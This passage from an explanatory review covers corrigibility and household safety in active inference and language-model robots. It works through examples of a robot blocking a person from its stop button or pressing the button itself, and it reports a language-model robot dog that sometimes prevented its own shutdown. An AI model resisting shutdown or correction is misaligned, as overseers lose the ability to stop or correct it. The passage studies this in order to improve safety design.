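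Suppose a robot has to bring a cup to a table, with preferred probabilities of 0.9 for delivering it and 0.1 for failing to. Somebody is walking towards the stop button, and the robot predicts a 50% chance of shutdown before it arrives. It could also take a route that keeps the person away from the button. If both routes would teach it the same amount, the scores are

Carry on: 0.5 × 0.11 + 0.5 × 2.30 = 1.20

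Keep the person away: 0.11

The robot blocks the person, although its preferences don't include staying on. It would do this only if its model linked the button to shutdown and shutdown to a missing cup, and if it had some way to prevent the shutdown. The hand-written models of the Ghent and VERSES robots track places and objects but apparently have no variable for a stop button, so those robots could not take one into account when planning. A learned world model might learn these links if its training data included shutdowns.

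The result also depends on how the planner scores the time after shutdown. The example counts that time as a failed delivery. If the planner instead stops adding penalties at shutdown, it has a reason to prefer shutdown, because the penalty −ln p is never negative. Ten more steps without a delivery would add 23.0 to the total penalty, while ten steps switched off would add nothing, so the robot might press the button itself.

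Even if the designer makes being off exactly as preferred as any other outcome, the information term can make the robot favour staying on, because it learns nothing while off. If staying on would resolve one 50–50 question, the advantage is 0.693 nats. A planner that only maximised expected reward would not have this incentive unless the answer could help it get more reward.

*Active Inference as a formalisation of instrumental convergence* goes further and equates the two ideas. It assumes that an agent minimises expected free energy over an indefinite future, which gives the agent a reason to get better at planning and carrying out its plans. Current robots look only a few moves or seconds ahead, so the argument hardly applies to them. But a robot needs to look ahead only to the end of one delivery to block the person.

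### Accepting correction

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes two versions of what designers want. Soares and colleagues asked in 2015 for *corrigible* agents, which tolerate or assist attempts to alter them or turn them off, do not deceive their programmers, and repair safety measures that break. Thornley's narrower version requires only that an agent shut down when someone presses its shutdown button and not try to prevent or cause the press. The paper makes the requirement depend on the circumstances, which matters for robots because cutting the power to a drone in flight, or to an arm holding a heavy part over someone's hand, could cause an injury.

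One proposal is to make the robot uncertain about its goal, which fits with treating the person's wishes as a hidden state. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reviews the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which an agent keeps its off switch working because a person's decision to use it is evidence that the agent was about to do something wrong.

A small version shows when this works. Let b be the robot's belief that the person wants the planned action, which is worth +1 if they do and −1 if they don't. The robot can disable the switch and act, or leave the switch alone and let the person decide. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, the expected values are

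Disable the switch: b − (1 − b) = 2b − 1

Leave it alone: b(1 − e) − (1 − b)e = b − e

Leaving the switch alone is better only if e is less than 1 − b. In the earlier joystick example, the robot was 82% sure of the cup after three pushes, so it would leave the switch alone if it expected the person to be wrong less than 18% of the time. After a second of pushing, it was 99.3% sure, and the limit fell to 0.7%. The robot was wrong both times, so its overconfidence weakened its reason to accept correction when it most needed correcting.

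*The Veto Variable* notes a further weakness. If the robot can get the same information elsewhere, it may disable the switch, gather that information, and only then decide.

A preference for obeying the stop button would not guarantee obedience, because the planner could trade it against other preferences. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a related limit on agents that maximise the discounted sum of a single reward. No such reward can satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria in every POMDP of the class it considers, in which the agent has an off action. The paper proposes separate objectives in a strict order, so that the agent considers its task only after the safety objectives have ruled out unacceptable actions. Expected free energy is not a discounted reward, so the proof doesn't automatically apply to it, but a designer who combines obedience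 and deliveries in one score faces the same kind of trade-off.

Wilson and colleagues infer instead that as an agent's *empowerment* rises, external constraints become less effective and people must govern it through its preferences. Empowerment is the most information an agent's choice of action can carry about what it will observe next. In their maze, one side holds cheese and the other a shock, and the agent stays trapped on whichever side it enters. It can first visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. At the start, left and right look equally uncertain, so the agent has two distinguishable options and an empowerment of 1 bit. After the cue it has three, or 1.58 bits. Once it is trapped, its empowerment is zero.

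The experiment doesn't support this, because it tested no constraints. Empowerment also depends on what the designer counts as an observation. Wilson and colleagues point out that in pymdp's version of the maze, which also reports the agent's position, empowerment is at its maximum from the start. By their rule, that agent would need a different kind of governance before it had learned anything. A switch that cuts motor power works equally well whether empowerment is 0 or 1.58 bits, provided that someone can reach it. The inference has some basis, because a robot with more control over its surroundings may have more ways to keep people from reaching the switch. Still, shaping the preferences should supplement the switch, not replace it.

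No published experiment appears to have tested whether an active inference robot accepts shutdown or a change to its goals. The closest are trials in which people pushed against the robot. The humanoid Torobo resisted more when its designers gave its own expectations more weight. This is a form of resistance to correction, but it involved no plan to avoid being stopped. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a robot dog controlled by a language model sometimes acted to prevent its own shutdown.

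### What household safety benchmarks measure

Safety researchers have measured household hazards more systematically in agents driven by language models. *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,027 household tasks with eight types of hazard, such as fires and falls. Its tests check whether each action is safe and whether the final state is safe. A robot that cooks a meal and leaves the stove on completes its task but fails the second check.

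Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SafeBranch*, published in August, tried to train such hazards away. Their agent, a model that processes images and text, attempts a task in a simulator. If it does something unsafe, such as putting a peach on a dirty plate, the training proceeds as follows:

1. A second model identifies the step that caused the problem and gives a hint.
2. The simulator returns to that step, and the agent uses the hint to choose a safer action.
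3. The researchers remove the hint and train the agent to prefer the safer action in the same situation.

On 32 test tasks from the IS-Bench benchmark, the original agent completed 21, but only one safely. The trained agent completed 19, nine of them safely. Of its ten unsafe completions, nine left a hazard at the end. The researchers used the same 32 tasks to choose which version of the trained agent to report, so the results may slightly overstate its performance. In a variant with unfamiliar target objects, safe completions rose from 4.8% to 46.9%.

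On SafetyALFRED, which uses a different simulator, the share of hazards that the agent handled correctly changed unevenly:

| Hazard | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Misused appliances | 4.8% | 20.2% |
| Property damage | 3.4% | 42.8% |
| Poor hygiene | 63.0% | 71.1% |
| Spoiled food | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Falls and trips | 0% | 7.8% |
| All | 27.4% | 43.8% |

The training produced no examples for falls and trips, and the agent still missed more than nine in ten of those hazards. Lee and colleagues say their results do not establish that the method works on real robots. The benchmarks also check facts such as whether a burner is on, but they do not measure how hard an arm presses against someone.

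Both papers tested only agents built on language models. The Habitat tasks that the VERSES robot attempted did not measure most of these hazards. The checks would work just as well for an active inference robot, because they are based on its actions and the state it leaves behind, not on its beliefs.

They could also reveal hazards that nobody wrote into the robot's model. With a hand-written model, a designer can add a preference or a final check for "burner off" in minutes, but has to think of it first. Huang and colleagues collected many of their hazards by watching agents at work, because people's lists missed some. Their agents took food out of a refrigerator and left the door open, although people had assumed that closing it was too simple to get wrong. If an active inference robot's model had no variable for the door, the robot would log a completed task and no error.
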